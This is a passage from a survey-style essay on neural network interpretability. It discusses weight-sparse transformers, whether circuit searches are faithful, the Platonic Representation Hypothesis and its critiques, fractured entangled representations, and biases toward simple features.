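Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tested the trade-off by forcing language models to be simpler inside and measuring how much performance they lost. Working at OpenAI, they trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

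They then wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether a single or a double quotation mark should close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it with every other part of the model frozen at its average activation. Circuits in the sparse models had about one sixteenth as many connections as circuits in dense models with the same loss on ordinary code.

The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early layer computes two signals at the opening mark. One is positive for any quotation mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head, a component that copies information between positions, uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string.

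Another circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. They then found this mistake in the full model and in dense models of similar ability.

In a model of fixed size, having more zero weights made circuits smaller but raised the loss. When Gao and colleagues made the model larger and kept the number of nonzero weights the same, circuits shrank and the loss fell. The main drawback was that sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability. The researchers also struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still lists both limits.

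### Checks on sparse models

A replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits, but found that the search for circuits can produce ones the model doesn't use. One test used a nonsensical task, completing a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this correctly more than 95% of the time. The circuit for the real task, choosing "he" or "she", had about 10 nodes.

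In another test, the model had to choose the pronoun that matched the first of two names. The search used only sentences with one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. Many of the circuits did this and failed almost completely when both names had the same gender, although the full model gave the right pronoun a probability of 81% in those cases. These results are evidence of a problem with the search method rather than with sparse training. The replication also set the rest of the model to zero instead of to its average, which may have made the failures worse.

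In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) examined one weight at a time instead of searching for circuits. They removed a weight, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when that weight matters. They counted a weight as readable only if the rule also held on several samples of new text. In two sparse models, 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights passed, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense ones. Sparse training helps, but most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no short description.

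Limiting how many neurons are active seems to harm performance less than limiting the number of weights. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories, allowing only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to be active on a token. A language model then used short descriptions of the neurons to predict when they would fire. It was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss, 66.7% for a dense model of the same width, and 50% for guessing. According to their fitted formula, a layer with 8 active neurons instead of 64 needs to be only about 2.3 times as wide to keep the loss the same.

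When a narrower dense layer was trained to imitate a sparse one, each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse neurons, so in this case having too few neurons did produce polysemantic ones.

Removing weights after training doesn't have the same effect. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, pruned 70% or 90% of the weights from an image classifier and retrained the rest. The remaining weights separated more cleanly into groups, but the circuits behind the network's decisions contained slightly more nodes than before, so the network was no easier to read. Pruning 90% of the weights also lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

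Together, these studies show a trade-off when width or computing power is limited. They don't show that it would remain if both were plentiful.

### Better models that resemble one another

If better models were also better organised, we might expect them to organise their inputs in similar ways. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that they do, and that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of the world. The name refers to Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind what we perceive.

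Two networks may have layers of different widths, so their activations can't be compared number by number. Huh and colleagues instead compare which inputs have similar activations within each network. For each input, they list the k inputs with the most similar activations in each network and compute the share that appears in both lists. The score is the average of this share over all inputs. To compare a vision model with a language model, they give the vision model photographs and the language model the matching captions.

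Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations, while the weaker ones differed from the strong ones and from each other. Language models that predicted text better also agreed more with vision models, even though they had not been trained on images. But the highest agreement scores between language and vision models were only about 0.16, which means that, in a set of 1,024 pairs, the two models shared on average 1.6 of an item's ten nearest neighbours, compared with 0.1 by chance.

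Huh and colleagues suggest several reasons for convergence that match both accounts of generalisation. Few representations work well for many tasks at once, so training on many tasks narrows the range of representations a model can learn. Larger networks are also more likely to be able to represent the best solution, and a bias towards simple functions would lead them to similar functions.

They also analyse an idealised case. A contrastive model learns to tell observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. At its best, it gives observations a and b the similarity

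log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

up to a constant, where P(a, b) is the probability that they occur together. If every event produced exactly one image and one caption, images would occur together exactly as often as their captions, so a vision model and a language model would learn the same similarities. Real captions leave out most of what a photograph shows. Huh and colleagues did find more agreement with more detailed captions.

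### How far the agreement goes

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that the result depends on the measure. A common alternative, centred kernel alignment (CKA), uses the similarities between all pairs of inputs instead of only the nearest neighbours. If K1 and K2 are the two networks' tables of similarities, adjusted to have an average of zero, then

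CKA = (sum of the products of matching entries) / (‖K1‖ ‖K2‖)

Unrelated networks can score well above zero on this similarity measure if their layers are wide compared with the number of inputs. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs to choose from. Larger models may therefore look more alike simply because they are larger.

To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled which photograph went with which caption and recomputed the best score each time. They counted only similarity above the level that the shuffled data reached 5% of the time. The correction lowered the correlation between CKA and a language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that as models improve, their representations become more similar in which inputs are close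 to each other, but not in the distances between them. This narrows the hypothesis without refuting it, since Huh and colleagues' main results already used shared neighbours.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that even the shared neighbours reflect only broad categories. Among 1,024 photographs, a car's nearest neighbour may be the only other car, so it is the same in both models. Among millions, the nearest neighbour may be a car seen from the same angle in the vision model, but a caption about the same make in the language model. When the researchers raised the number of pairs to compare against from 1,024 to 15 million, agreement on the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while agreement between two vision models stayed stable. With recent language models, the rise in agreement with ability also levelled off.

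### Why agreement does not make a model readable

Two models can agree perfectly even if people can read the neurons of only one. Rotating a layer's activations can make every neuron polysemantic, but it doesn't change the similarity between any two inputs, so both measures would give a perfect score when comparing the original layer with the rotated one.

Two models may also agree because they both use features people don't recognise. In Ilyas and colleagues' experiment with mislabelled images, a new network learned from invisible changes that another network had produced. Convergence could still help researchers, because an explanation of one model might apply to others.

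*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (2025) tested whether vision models that organise images more as people do also generalise better. Muttenthaler and colleagues trained a teacher model to imitate people's choices of the odd one out among three images. They then used it to judge a much larger set of images and fine-tuned existing vision models on its judgements. They aimed to add the levels of distinction people use, from fine ones between similar things to broad ones such as living or not living, because the existing models captured these levels only in part.

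The adjusted models agreed better with human judgements, including new judgements at several levels of abstraction. They also did better on a range of standard tasks and on images from sources unlike their training data. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between ability and similarity, because the researchers changed the representation and generalisation improved.

However, the human judgements also gave the models information that their original training lacked, and this may explain the improvement. A model that groups images as people do also isn't necessarily readable, because rotating its representation would change what each neuron responds to without changing the groupings. People may still find its errors easier to anticipate, even if its neurons are hard to interpret.

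Cammarata's improved image classifier is more direct evidence that a network can both learn well and be readable, though this evidence depends on one researcher's judgement of readability.

### Two networks that draw the same picture

Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, argue that good performance doesn't guarantee good internal organisation. They used networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's position as input and outputs that pixel's colour, so running it at every position produces the whole picture. Each hidden neuron also has a value at every position, so they could display everything it does as an image.

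Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose pictures they liked and a program produced altered versions of the networks that generated them. Over many rounds, visitors bred pictures of a skull, a butterfly and an apple without setting out to make them. Kumar, Clune and colleagues then used gradient descent to train networks with the same layout to draw the same pictures. The final images were nearly identical. Hidden neurons in the evolved networks showed recognisable parts and symmetries, but many in the trained networks showed irregular patchworks.

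In a test called a weight sweep, the researchers gradually changed one weight and watched how the picture changed. In the evolved skull network, one weight opened and closed the mouth and another changed an eye. In the trained network, similar changes mostly distorted the picture in ways with no clear meaning.

They call what they saw in the trained networks a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate pieces of the network compute what a single piece could, such as the two halves of a symmetrical face. It is entangled because changing one part of the picture also disturbs others. They hypothesise that large models trained by gradient descent have the same problem, and that it harms the models' ability to generalise, create and keep learning.

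These networks are tiny, so the result is weak evidence about language models. The task also has no new data in the usual sense, because a network only has to draw the picture correctly. The experiment therefore shows that networks with the same output can differ in how orderly their internals are, but it doesn't show that networks with different internals can generalise equally well. The two methods differ in more than the use of gradient descent. The evolved networks grew from simpler ones, and people kept only those whose pictures they liked, while the trained networks had to copy a finished picture.

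Gradient descent can also produce orderly solutions, such as the waves in the network that learned modular addition. That solution was also the one that generalised, which suggests that orderliness and generalisation may be connected when the test includes cases the network has not seen.

### Simple features take up more room

Even when a network uses several features equally well, some may be far easier to find in its activations than others. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to report several features of each input. The features mattered equally to the tasks, and the networks learned all of them well. Some features were simple to compute, and others required combining parts of the input, as XOR does. The simple features accounted for much more of the variation in the activations,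 and features that the network learned earlier also tended to account for more.

A small example shows why this matters. Suppose a layer stores a simple feature a and a complex feature b, each equal to +1 or −1 independently and at random, along two directions at right angles:

h = (3a, b)

The next layer can recover both exactly by dividing the first number by 3. But a has variance 9 and b has variance 1, so a sparse autoencoder could ignore b completely and still explain 90% of the total variance.

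Similarity measures have the same problem. The tables of similarities for a and b are uncorrelated and equally large, so the CKA between this network and one that stores only a is 9/√(9² + 1²), or 0.99. For a network that stores only b, it is 1/√(9² + 1²), or 0.11. This network computes both features perfectly, yet by CKA it looks almost identical to one that can't compute b and almost unrelated to one that can.

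A preference for simple functions may help networks generalise, but it could also mislead people trying to interpret them. It makes simple features stand out and complex ones easy to miss, even when a network's output depends equally on both. Agreement between models may partly reflect the same bias, if different networks all represent the same simple features most strongly.

### Experiments that would separate the answers

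Any decisive experiment needs a better measure of readability, because dictionaries kept close to random directions score well on some of the usual measures. One option is to give readers an explanation of part of a network, ask them to predict how the output will change when the inputs are altered, and compare their accuracy with that of readers given explanations of random directions.

Researchers could test for a trade-off by training dense and sparse language models to the same loss at several sizes and measuring how much more width and computing power the sparse ones need to reach a given level of readability. If that factor keeps growing with size, readability and performance conflict, but if it stays constant or shrinks, the conflict is mainly about the extra width and computing power needed.

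If networks that generalise better are also easier to read, then among networks that fit their training data equally well, those with higher test accuracy should be easier to read. Grokking offers one way to test this. Researchers could create other comparisons by scaling a network's output to make its training lazier or richer, or by replacing some of the labels with random ones. Some of the tasks should be ones where nobody knows the right features beforehand, since modular addition may be unusually easy to describe.

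Researchers could test whether equally accurate networks can differ in internal order by training many networks to the same test accuracy in different ways, such as ordinary training, sparse training and gradual growth from small networks. They could then compare how readable the networks are and how many examples each needs to learn a related task. Large differences in readability with no difference in later learning would suggest that readability and later learning are independent. If the more orderly networks needed fewer examples, internal order would have an advantage that the original test did not measure, as Kumar, Clune and colleagues predict.
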